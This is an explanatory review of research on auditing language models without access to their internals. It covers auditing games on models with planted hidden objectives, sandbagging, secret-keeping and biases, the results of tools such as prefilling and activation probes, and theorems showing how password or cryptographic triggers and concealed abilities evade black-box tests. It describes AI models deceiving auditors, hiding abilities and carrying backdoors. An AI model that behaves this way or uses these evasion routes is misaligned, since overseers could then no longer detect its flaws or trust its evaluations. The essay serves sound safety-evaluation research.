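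*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model over time using only output tokens, at about a thirtieth of the cost of existing methods. It uses prompts on which two tokens tie for the highest logit. Suppose "Canberra" and "Sydney" both have a logit of 12, and an update raises one of them by 0.1. Sampling at a temperature of 0.1 divides that gap by 0.1 to get 1, which moves the split from 50–50 to 73–27. The same update would have no visible effect on a prompt where "Canberra" led by 2. But the analysis behind the method assumes a low temperature, which users can't set on GPT-6 Astra or, through Anthropic's compatible interface, on recent Claude models.

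These tests detect a change, but only Finlayson and colleagues offer a way to locate it within the model. In the toy model, Melbourne's logit equals Canberra's plus Sydney's for every prompt. If the logits for a prompt changed but this relation still held, W would probably be the same, and the cause would lie earlier, such as in a new hidden instruction or partial fine-tuning. If the relation changed, the provider would have altered the last layer. In a test on the open Pythia models, such relations identified which saved version of a model had produced an output. The method requires log-probabilities for thousands of tokens, which the interfaces of the strongest closed models no longer provide.

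### Different internals with the same outputs

Even perfect knowledge of a model's outputs would leave much of its inside undetermined. Consider a network with one input, x, and two hidden units that use ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

y = 3 × ReLU(2x) + 4 × ReLU(x − 1).

At x = 2, the units have activations of 4 and 1, and y is 12 + 4 = 16. Swapping the two units changes the activations to 1 and 4, but y is still 16. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten gives 0.3 × ReLU(20x). Its activation rises from 4 to 40, but it still contributes 12. This rescaling leaves the unit's contribution unchanged for every x, because ReLU(c × z) = c × ReLU(z) whenever c is positive.

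Ten hidden units can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders without changing the outputs. Rescaling the units also preserves the outputs in ReLU networks, but not always in language models, many of which use smoother functions. Someone who sees only the outputs therefore cannot learn that "unit 7 has an activation of 40". This matters little for understanding how the model works, because the reordered and rescaled networks carry out the same steps with different labels and units of measurement.

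Two systems can also reach the same answers by different methods. For example, one program might add two single digits by looking up the pair in a table of all 100 sums, while another calculates the sum. If the task contains only these 100 questions, testing both programs on every question cannot distinguish them.

A language model can't be a lookup table, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, far more than any set of weights could store. But several compact methods may fit its outputs. To add 37 and 45, a model could add the units and carry the one, or it could add 40 to 37 and then add 5. Mistakes can help distinguish these methods, since a model that sometimes fails to carry will get particular sums wrong. If both methods produce the same answers and mistakes, however, an evaluator can't tell from the outputs which one the model used.

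### Moore's machines

Edward Moore's *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) analysed this problem for machines with a finite number of internal states. At each step, the current state determines the output, and the state and the input together determine the next state. An experimenter chooses the inputs and reads the outputs but can't open the machine.

Moore proved that, for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would give the same results in that experiment but behave differently in another. More experiments reduce this problem, and a known limit on the number of states makes it solvable in principle. A language model may therefore behave unexpectedly on untested prompts.

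He also showed that machines with different internal states can behave identically in every experiment. In the example below, two machines receive a series of zeros and ones and report whether the number of ones so far is odd. The first machine has two states. The second has four because it counts the ones and returns to 0 at every fourth one.

| Ones received so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
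| State of the two-state machine | even | odd | even | odd | even | odd |
| State of the four-state machine | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Output of both | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

The second machine keeps track of whether the count is divisible by four, and the first does not. No sequence of inputs will reveal this difference, but anyone who could look at the states would see it. Moore proved that, among machines that can get from any state to any other, each group of indistinguishable machines has exactly one with the fewest states, ignoring how the states are named. An experimenter can therefore hope to find the machine with the fewest states that fits the outputs, but the real machine may have more.

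What a model represents internally can affect what it does after further training, even if its present outputs don't depend on it. The difference between the two machines is harmless if nobody ever modifies them. But suppose a developer later adjusts how the states determine the output, much as fine-tuning adjusts a language model. The four-state machine could then start to treat every fourth one differently, while the two-state machine would first need new states.

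### Can an open model stand in for a closed one?

Evaluators who can't see inside a closed model sometimes study an open one instead. This is easiest to justify when an interface serves a model whose weights are public. If the interface passes an identity test, the evaluator can run the same weights and read their activations, though the provider may have made a change the test missed. For a closed model, evaluators usually argue that if an open model behaves the same way, the mechanism that produces the behaviour in the open model also produces it in the closed one. This argument relies on the unstated premise that models with similar outputs have similar mechanisms. Moore's machines and the two methods of addition show that the premise isn't true in general. It may still be true of many pairs of language models, but that needs evidence.

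One candidate for a reconstruction is a distilled copy, an open model trained on the closed model's replies. Carlini and colleagues distinguish copies that match the original's accuracy on some subject from copies that give nearly the same outputs on every input, but neither kind needs to have the same internals as the original. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) proves that an efficient algorithm can use well-chosen queries to learn any language model whose output distribution is low-rank. These include hidden Markov models, which produce text by moving between hidden states. But the algorithm learns the probabilities of the outputs, and different sets of hidden states can produce the same probabilities.

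In practice, the outputs of distilled copies also differ from the original's. If a copy gives the same answer as the original 95 percent of the time, and the original deceives users in 1 percent of its replies, the copy might never deceive anyone. The evaluator should check that the copy shows the behaviour under study before looking for its cause.

Another option is an open model from the same family, or one with similar design and training. Gao and colleagues found that the outputs of 13 models resembled each other more within families than among models of the same size, and they suggest training data as the reason. But a shared family name doesn't guarantee similar outputs, since those of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were not close.

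One comparison suggests that similar outputs are a poor guide to how easily findings about internals will transfer between models. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B's predecessor explained Llama-3.1-8B's activations about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself did. Llama-3.1-70B was much worse at explaining whole activation vectors, even though Gao and colleagues' test sometimes failed to distinguish its replies from Llama-3.1-8B's. The comparison is imperfect because the 70B model needed an extra layer to read the vectors and the two studies did not use exactly the same model versions.

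An evaluator can also have an open model read the closed model's transcripts and record the open model's activations. Suppose the closed model writes, "The capital of Australia is Sydney," and the evaluator wants to know whether it was lying or mistaken. A probe on the open model might classify the sentence as false. This would show that the open model's activations distinguish the sentence from true ones, but it wouldn't answer the evaluator's question about the closed model.

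This limit applies to any reader, however capable, because the reader's activations depend only on the transcript and its own weights. If a lying model and a mistaken model produce the same transcript, the reader's activations will be the same for both. A probe on an open reader can still be a useful scanner, and might detect patterns in the text that people overlook. Evaluators should validate it like any other scanner and describe its result as a fact about the text.

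Researchers could use pairs of open models to test whether one model's internal mechanisms predict another's. They would treat one model as closed, predict its internal mechanism from the other, and then examine its internals to check the prediction. Success on many pairs with different sizes and training methods would support applying findings from open models to similar closed ones. The support would be weaker for a closed model much larger than any tested, or one with an unusual design such as the looped layers reported for Astra.

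Findings from an open model are also a good source of hypotheses about a closed one. If researchers find that the professor's hint works in an open model through a representation that responds to academic titles, they can predict that "Dr" and "Dean" will also sway the closed model, and test this with prompts. A correct prediction makes the hypothesis more useful, but the closed model might respond to these titles through a different mechanism.

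### Full access can leave several explanations too

Researchers with all the weights and activations may also disagree about what a model is doing. Consider a unit that takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and adds them. Its activation is 0, 1 or 2. One researcher might describe it as a counter. Another might say that it combines two logical features, "at least one input is on" and "both inputs are on", since

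a + b = (a OR b) + (a AND b).

Both descriptions give the right activation for all four inputs. If a researcher sets the activation to 2 by hand, both also predict the same effect on later layers, which receive only the number. Sparse autoencoders raise a similar problem on a larger scale, because their features can change with the random seed.

This weakens the claim that access to activations would settle what a model "really" represents, but evaluators with that access still know more than those with only outputs. The researchers who disagree about the adding unit know its inputs, weights and activation, and can measure what happens when they change it. They disagree about how to describe a known computation. An evaluator with only outputs does not know which computation took place, and may be choosing between models that would behave differently after the next round of training.

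## Do auditors with access to activations find more?

Auditors who can read a model's activations don't always find more flaws than auditors who see only its outputs. In the experiments published so far, activation tools have improved auditors' results on some models and worsened them on others. The largest gains have usually come from black-box tools that change the model's input or how it replies. Most of these experiments used open models with flaws planted by researchers. Several of the best black-box tools also need more control over the model than an ordinary chat interface gives.

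### Why researchers plant the flaws

When two auditors disagree about whether a commercial model has a hidden bias, nobody can tell which is right. Researchers therefore compare auditors on model organisms, which are models with flaws the researchers planted. In an auditing game, investigators who don't know the flaw try to find it, and the researchers check their conclusions.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which four teams had different access to the same model. The model had a hidden objective involving reward hacking and had been trained further not to reveal it. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four results are too few to separate the effect of access from differences in skill, method and luck, and the teams couldn't play again once they knew the answer. Later researchers have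 often used language models as auditors because a model can repeatedly start the same investigation from scratch.

### Guessing a model's secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it.

| Family | What the model conceals | What the auditor has to guess |
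|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A word, such as "gold", about which it gives hints | The word, in one guess |
| Secret side constraint | An encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish, which it obeys | The instruction, in five guesses |
| User gender | The user's gender, which shapes its advice | Male or female, in one guess |

The auditor was a small language model that knew what kind of secret to look for. For words and genders, its score was the share of correct guesses. For instructions, GPT-4 rated how close each of its five guesses came in meaning to the real instruction, and the highest rating was the score. In the baseline condition, the auditor received only a prompt and the audited model's reply, and in the others it also received the output of one tool.

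On ordinary conversations, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders raised the auditor's success in most settings. Cywiński and colleagues checked whether this help came from the secret by extracting the same kind of information from the models before the secret training. That information helped only with the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. In the other settings it did not help, and it sometimes misled the auditor.

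A second set of prompts consisted of direct requests for the secret, and for these the auditor could also use black-box tools. With prefilling, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. With user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. Both raised the auditor's success rate above 90 percent for encoded instructions and gender. The activation tools also beat the baseline for these two secrets, but by a smaller margin, and no tool helped much with the secret word.

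Cywiński and colleagues conclude that black-box tools based on prefilling did best in all settings. However, the direct questions put activation tools at a disadvantage, because a model can refuse to answer without retrieving its secret, and then its activations may contain no sign of it. The auditor had no black-box tools for ordinary conversations, where the model was using its secret, so the study doesn't show which kind of tool would do better there.

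### AuditBench

In those experiments, the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to test auditors without this information. It has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. There are four versions for each behaviour, because the researchers taught it through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess.

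The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten predictions, and the run counted as a success if a judge model matched any of them to the hidden behaviour. With 16 runs per model, each overall percentage below comes from 896 runs.

| Tool added to plain chat | Success |
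|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user persona sampling or raw text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model writing the inputs | 51.6% |
| User persona sampling, with the helper | 53.2% |
| Raw text completion, with the helper | 58.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In raw text completion, the model continues a piece of text without the usual chat format. Honesty steering is an activation tool that adds a vector to the model's activations to push it towards honest answers. The other four activation tools were the logit lens, sparse autoencoders, a second kind of steering aimed at confession, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words. Their effect depended on how the researchers had made the model:

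| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change with an activation tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

The four groups are the same size, so these changes almost cancel out, and the activation tools did about as well as plain chat on average. Honesty steering lowers that average, while the other four tools averaged between 38 and 39 percent, slightly above plain chat.

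Sheshadri and colleagues had used 12 of the 56 models to adjust the tools, including six of the 14 in the first group. This may have inflated that group's gain, although the second group also contains six of the 12 and shows almost no gain.

In one of the best results for activations, the model's hidden behaviour was scepticism towards proposals to regulate AI. The investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles. The autoencoders showed features related to AI governance, which led the investigator to ask about specific policies. But prefilling and raw text completion, both used with the helper, each succeeded in 15 runs. The model was also one of the 12 used to adjust the tools.

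Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. No activation tool helped the investigator find this. User persona sampling with the helper revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had taught the behaviour, because the model wrote user messages in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic.

The best black-box tools had an advantage over most of the activation tools because their helper wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and could follow a hint from the investigator. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles always analysed the same 50 general prompts. Without the helper, the black-box tools did no better than plain chat, so much of the gap between the best black-box score of 58.0 percent and the activation tools' scores may come from the number and variety of inputs. AuditBench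 did not test activation tools on inputs chosen the same way, or combine them with the best black-box tools.

### From useful evidence to a correct finding

Some tools produced good evidence in separate tests but did not help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. In one test, they ran each tool on fixed inputs and asked a judge that had been told the hidden behaviour whether the output pointed to it. The investigator's task is harder because it must think of the behaviour before it can recognise evidence for it.

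For example, one model wrote code that passed the listed test cases without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions. These are a good clue if you already know the behaviour, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed it. Investigators can also misinterpret black-box evidence. Petri's summaries of another model directly described it growing more enthusiastic over a conversation, but the investigator mistook this for sycophancy.

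In other runs, the investigator made little use of its tool. In two thirds of the runs where raw text completion was available, the investigator never tried it. When it could prefill the model's responses, it often supplied words the model would probably have written anyway.

A tool can also distract the investigator. Models under honesty steering often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. When the investigator read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with plain chat. It found one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found another, concern for animal welfare, in only 37, down from 60.

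The value of activations in these tests therefore depends partly on the investigator, which here was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. A stronger model might make better use of noisy activation data, but it might also write better prompts without a helper, so it is hard to predict which kind of tool would benefit more.

### Five models, two of them sandbagging

Human experts can also fail to use good evidence from activations. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which this happened, run by the UK AI Security Institute with the research group FAR.AI. A red team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed (sandbagged) on some tests. It also gave three of the models odd habits that might attract suspicion. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying prompts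 and using probes for deception. In a second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Sandbagged on a hacking test | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Baobab | Benign, but overused double negatives | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
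| Maple | Benign, but sometimes switched languages | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Yew | Benign small model, made to look larger | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in phase one and two in phase two. Random guessing would get 2.5 right on average. The team probably exaggerated its confidence, because to win it had to assign each sandbagger at least a 90 percent probability of sandbagging.

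Reading transcripts led to several false alarms. Baobab scored 49.9 percent on a difficult science test, and an automated reader suggested that it had aimed for a score that would look neither weak nor strong. Yew was a copy of the small reference model, which the blue team knew to be benign, but with extra layers that did nothing. These layers made Yew look larger, so the team expected it to do better and became suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed. Cedar's mistakes, by contrast, looked like those of a genuinely weaker model, and the team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts.

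The probes did better on Cedar, giving it clearly higher deception scores across many tests. No other model showed such a consistent pattern. The blue team did not trust this result enough to act on it and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy.

The team had reasons to doubt the probes, which responded to double negatives and repeated answer options in Baobab and Oak whether or not the model was underperforming. Maple's scores also looked high, but only because the team had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations. A larger set would have removed this false alarm. Oak's scores did not rise even when the team told the model to underperform, so the team rightly ignored those scores. Taylor and colleagues consider the probes arguably the most successful method of phase one, but the team could not confidently tell the correct alarm from the false ones.

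Training the models was the most useful method. After training on a single correct answer from a test, Cedar improved sharply on many tests, which convinced the team that Cedar had been hiding its ability. The team ran out of time before trying this on Oak's hacking test, where it would have raised the score by 35 percentage points. The method also produces false alarms. It raised Baobab's science score by 10 points, and the team kept suspecting Baobab. An evaluator doesn't need activations for this method and could in principle use it through an interface that offers fine-tuning.

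The game does not compare auditors with and without activations, because the same team had both kinds of tool. It is also small and deliberately difficult. In a trial game with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers by reading transcripts and raised no false alarms.

### Comparing activation tools with the prompt alone

Activation oracles and similar tools use a second language model to describe the first model's activations in words. The second model has its own knowledge, so its description may be accurate without depending on anything the first model knows. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two such tools, Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT).

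In the first experiment, a target model processed a text about, for example, the United States. The describing model received the target's activations and a question, such as which currency the country uses. For comparison, a model of the same type received the question and the original text instead of the activations.

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text without activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
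| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

The activations added nothing on average. When a model that describes activations answers "dollar", it may have recovered only the words "United States" from the activations and supplied the currency from what it learned in training. Li and colleagues showed that this is possible by training another model to reconstruct the original text from the activations. For most types of question, answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as LIT's.

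They then trained the target model, but not the describing model, on biographies of invented people with invented favourite foods, sports and other attributes. Both tools scored zero on all six attributes. In the reverse test, they trained only the describing model on the invented facts. The tools should have scored zero again, since the target's activations could not contain these facts, but the scores ranged from 12 to 50 percent, depending on the tool and the attribute.

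An auditor who used such a tool could therefore mistake the describing model's knowledge for the target's. The experiments covered only two tools and models of about 8 billion parameters, so they don't show that activation oracles or probes have the same fault. But they show why an activation tool needs to beat a text-only baseline before an auditor credits it with a finding. Cywiński and colleagues included such a baseline in their tests, and AuditBench used plain chat as one.

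### How the planted flaw affects the comparison

Planting a flaw can change a model in other ways, and these changes can favour either kind of auditor. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, describe one that hurts black-box auditors: some published model organisms learned to answer only "yes" or "no" when deciding whether to buy a car. Unlike a normal model, they give no reasons when an auditor asks them to explain the decision.

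Narrow training can also leave an obvious signature in the activations, which makes activation tools look better than they would on a normal model. In an earlier draft of their work, Cywiński and colleagues found that activation tools were unrealistically effective at revealing the secret word, because the training data had biased the model's activations towards it. They then retrained the models with ten times as many unrelated conversations mixed in.

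Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the car-buying models with a method that damaged their general abilities less. The logit lens tended to improve most as an auditing tool in the models whose general abilities recovered most. Damage to a model can therefore make activation tools look worse as well as better.

The same researchers then audited 163 models with planted biases in medical decisions. The three biases were recommending low doses for Asian patients, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, and diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis. The auditor, a language model, could question each model and read its reasoning, and in some runs it also had an activation tool. All three activation tools helped it find the racial bias, but honesty steering made its results worse for the age bias.

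Without access to activations, the auditor scored higher on models that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79). Activations can therefore add less to an audit when the model writes down its bias.

There is no simple way to correct for the effects of training. Among models with the racial bias, an activation tool called the Jacobian lens revealed more in those that kept more medical knowledge. But among models with the gender bias, it revealed less in those that kept more of their conversational ability. These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that better-preserved abilities caused either result.

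### A secret that researchers did not plant

Some Chinese developers have trained their language models to censor politically sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, so the models give false or evasive answers about them. The models sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they contain the correct information. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses these models to test auditing tools on concealment that the researchers did not create.

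One study compared two Qwen3 models' replies to 90 questions with more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model. The most reliable ways to get true information were raw text completion, prompts with examples of truthful answers, and fine-tuning on honest answers to unrelated questions. Fine-tuning raised the share of facts that the smaller model revealed over ten replies from 26 to 73 percent. Much of the benefit from the examples came from having earlier conversation in the prompt, since unrelated exchanges also helped.

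User persona sampling had worked well on two of the three planted secrets, but here it made the answers less truthful. A tool that works on model organisms may therefore not work on a secret that arose in another way.

Casademunt and colleagues also tested ways to detect false replies. They showed each censored model its own reply as though another model had written it, and asked whether the reply was accurate. This worked almost as well as asking an uncensored model. Linear probes were less accurate than this method on the larger Qwen3 model and about equal on the smaller one, though they took less compute to run. A separate investigation found no evidence that sparse autoencoders were effective for extracting the censored facts.

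One encouraging result is that the probes worked on censored subjects even though the researchers had trained them on general statements with instructions to be honest or dishonest. An auditor could therefore use such a probe to screen many replies with little compute, then question the model further about the replies the probe flags.

### Which tools can an outsider use?

The word "black-box" covers different degrees of control over a model. An ordinary customer can put examples in a prompt or ask a model to judge a reply. User persona sampling and raw text completion require control over the format that separates the user's messages from the model's, which standard interfaces usually set automatically. In AuditBench, plain chat is the configuration closest to ordinary access, so a typical outside evaluator has access most like that of the investigator that succeeded 35.5 percent of the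 time, not the one that succeeded 58.0 percent.

A provider could offer auditors raw text completion, prefilling and fine-tuning without revealing activations or weights. On current evidence, an outside evaluator who has to negotiate for access would often gain more from these three kinds of access than from activations alone.

These results may not apply to the strongest models. Nearly all the activation tests used models with 70 billion parameters or fewer. Casademunt and colleagues tried their two best prompting methods on three much larger open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, and both methods still worked. They didn't test steering or fine-tuning on these models because of their size. The published comparisons don't include any of the leading closed models.

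## How much can testing without internals rule out?

When an audit finds no flaw, the model may be safe, or the auditor may have missed the inputs that would reveal one. If the test inputs resemble those in real use, a clean result puts an upper limit on how often a behaviour is likely to occur. The result is much weaker evidence if the model behaves differently in use or deliberately hides an ability.

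### How many tests does a rare behaviour need?

Suppose a behaviour appears on a fraction e of test inputs. A single test misses it with probability 1 − e, so n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. To see the behaviour at least once with probability 1 − h, an evaluator needs

(1 − e)ⁿ ≤ h, which gives n ≥ ln(1/h) / (−ln(1 − e)) ≈ ln(1/h) / e.

The approximation works because −ln(1 − e) almost equals e when e is small. If a behaviour appears on 1 in 100,000 inputs, an evaluator needs 2.996 / 0.00001, or about 300,000, tests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

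In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates this number for several rates. She also calculates how many tests without a failure it would take to cut the odds that a model has a given failure rate, rather than half that rate, by a factor of 100. A regulator would need evidence this strong if they started from even odds and thought releasing an unsafe model was 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay.

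| Failure rate | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Clean tests that cut the odds 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts.

The evaluator also has to recognise the behaviour when it appears. If a scanner caught only 78 percent of true cases, as METR's best monitor did for sandbagging, testing for a behaviour with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 384,000 tests instead of 300,000.

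### What a clean run establishes

If n independent tests produce no failures, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate on such inputs is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so if none produces a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 0.57 percent, or 1 in 174.

A run of 520 prompts with no failures is good evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones. It lowers the odds that the failure rate is 1 percent rather than half a percent by a factor of about 14, but it lowers the odds that the rate is 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 200,000 by only about 0.3 percent.

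These figures assume independent tests, but benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template. If the prompts come in groups of 25 and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The 520 prompts then carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

Readers of a safety report also need to know what the developer counted. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 described harmful replies to 4 of 328 prompts, but Anthropic had sampled five replies to each. Without the number of harmful replies among all 1,640, a reader can't calculate the rate per reply. In nine public disclosures from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator, and no information on how closely results for similar prompts were correlated.

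Skilled attackers can do better than a fixed list of prompts because they adapt each attempt to the last reply. The attempts are then not independent, so the whole campaign counts as one test. Its value depends on how often it would succeed against safe and unsafe models. If it succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones, a failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. If it instead succeeds against 85 percent of safe models, a failed campaign cuts those odds by a factor of only 1.5.

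An evaluator can estimate the first rate by attacking a model organism. The estimate will be too high if the real model's flaw is harder to find than the model organism's.

A test run with no failures also supports conclusions only about the kind of input tested. If a model gives harmful replies only in Finnish, a million English tests without a failure put no upper bound on how often Finnish users will receive them. The evaluator needs a separate reason to believe that the test inputs represent real use.

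### Srivastava's theorems on hidden triggers

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) studies the case where test inputs differ from the inputs a model receives in use. An unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one except on certain trigger inputs. Triggers make up at most a fraction e of test inputs but at least a larger fraction d of inputs in use. Each trigger adds harm L, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the evaluator has to estimate the average harm in use.

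For an evaluator who draws n inputs at random from a fixed collection, Srivastava proves that every method of estimation has an expected error, for at least one of the two models, of at least

(d × L / 4) × (1 − e)ⁿ.

Suppose e is 1 in 100,000, d is one half, L is 1, and the evaluator runs 10,000 tests. The safe model's average harm is 0 and the unsafe model's is 0.5. There is a 90 percent chance that the tests include no trigger. If they include none, both models give the same replies, and the evaluator must give the same estimate for both. An estimate of 0.25 would be wrong by 0.25 for either model, and any other estimate would be further off for one of them. The formula gives a minimum error of 0.113, so if anything it understates the error.

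This theorem depends on the collection of inputs being fixed. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that developers rarely test in snow and then sell to someone in a snowy region. The test results would be misleading, but an evaluator who thought of snow could test the car in it.

Srivastava's second theorem covers evaluators who choose each input after seeing the earlier replies. The minimum error becomes

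(e × L / 4) × (1 − n × e).

With the same numbers, this is about 0.000002, or 50,000 times smaller than before. An evaluator who ran no tests and always reported zero harm would be wrong by only 0.00001 on average for the unsafe models in this theorem.

The bound is so small because Srivastava scatters the triggers at random to stop the evaluator from choosing inputs cleverly. Every input then has the same chance e of being a trigger, including inputs in use, so triggers are on average as rare in use as in testing. Srivastava acknowledges this, but readers could easily take the abstract's claim that "no black-box evaluator" can reliably estimate the risk to cover adaptive testing in full. Rare triggers can still matter if the harm is severe or the model has many users. At a billion requests a day, a rate of 1 in 100,000 means 10,000 failures daily.

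A third theorem uses cryptography to restore the large gap between testing and use. It relies on a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts, and the model behaves unsafely only if applying the function to the second part gives the first. Someone with the key can ensure that every input in use triggers this behavior, but an evaluator without it would almost never find a trigger in any feasible number of tests.

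The theorem assumes that the evaluator can't compute the function even in the easy direction. Otherwise, they could produce a trigger by picking any second part and calculating the matching first part. An evaluator with the weights might be able to extract the function from them, which would be an advantage of white-box access.

A simpler construction would also work against a black-box evaluator. If a model turns unsafe only when the prompt contains a random 128-bit password, the evaluator has practically no chance of guessing it, and this holds without any cryptographic assumption. The construction works because someone in the real world knows a secret that the evaluator does not. Deliberate sabotage fits this description well, but it is less clear that ordinary training would produce such a trigger.

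### Is the white-box evaluator better off?

Srivastava contrasts these limits with a theorem showing that an evaluator can estimate the average harm using a probe that detects when a trigger is active. If the probe detects 90 percent of triggers and wrongly flags 10 percent of other inputs, the theorem requires about 62,000 samples from real use, and as many test samples, to estimate the average harm to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence.

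But this evaluator's advantage in this comparison comes from having data from real use, which the black-box evaluator in the other theorems lacks, and not from the activations. A black-box evaluator with the same data could run the model on those inputs, score the replies and average the scores. Hoeffding's inequality shows that they would need only about 740 samples (ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²)).

The white-box proof also contains errors. The published text includes an abandoned derivation, and one of the correction formulas can give impossible results. If every input causes harm of 1, and the probe detects 70 percent of triggers and clears 90 percent of other inputs, the formula gives a harm of 1.33 on triggers. The theorems on black-box testing don't depend on this proof.

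### A floor on ability but no ceiling

Srivastava's unsafe model differs from a safe one on some inputs, so a test that happens to include one of them could expose it. But a model that hides an ability may never do anything that a weaker model wouldn't. Mahran (2026) analyses this case in *What Lies Beyond Perception* by asking which inputs the evaluator and the model can each tell apart. Each has a partition, which divides all possible inputs into groups whose members look the same to it.

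In Mahran's example, the inputs are 20 worked solutions to a problem. Each has valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. The judge reads only the final answer, so it sees ten groups of two. In what Mahran calls the echo test, the judge sends a solution and the model has to send back one that looks the same to the judge. Here are three models' replies to a flawed solution with the answer 8:

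| What the model can tell apart | Its reply | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answers, but it hides the former | Valid, 8 | Pass |
| Answers only | Valid, 8 | Pass |
| Answers only, and it misreads 8 as 3 | Valid, 3 | Fail |

A model that passes on all 20 solutions must be able to tell the ten answers apart, so passing sets a lower bound on its ability. The test sets no upper bound, because a model that can spot flawed reasoning gives the same replies as one that can't. Treating failure as a sign of concealment would make matters worse, since the only model that fails is an honest one that has trouble telling the answers apart.

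A second judge who reads the reasoning would let a cooperative model prove that it sees the flaws by returning a flawed solution for each flawed one. But a model that saw the flaws and still replied "valid" every time would fail on the same ten solutions as one that couldn't see them, so the judges could not tell which model was hiding something.

Mahran proves in general that a model can copy a weaker model's behaviour exactly if it can tell apart everything the weaker model can. No evaluator, however good, can then distinguish the two from behaviour alone. This last step is close to a truism, since identical replies give identical evidence. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a point about alignment similar to Moore's about machines, that a finite set of tests can't rule out different behaviour outside those tests.

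The result doesn't contradict the rule of three, because a clean run puts an upper limit on how often a model does something under test conditions, not on what the model is capable of doing.

Activation tools have a similar limit. If a probe gives the same reading for two inputs, the model may still represent them differently. A probe that finds nothing therefore proves absence only if it keeps all the information in the representation it reads.

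### How far is the partition argument from real models?

For simplicity, Mahran assumes that the model always gives the same reply to the same input, carries no memory from one test to the next, and distinguishes two inputs either completely or not at all. Real models can distinguish inputs partly or unreliably. The floor also requires the judge to test every input, which is impossible with language.

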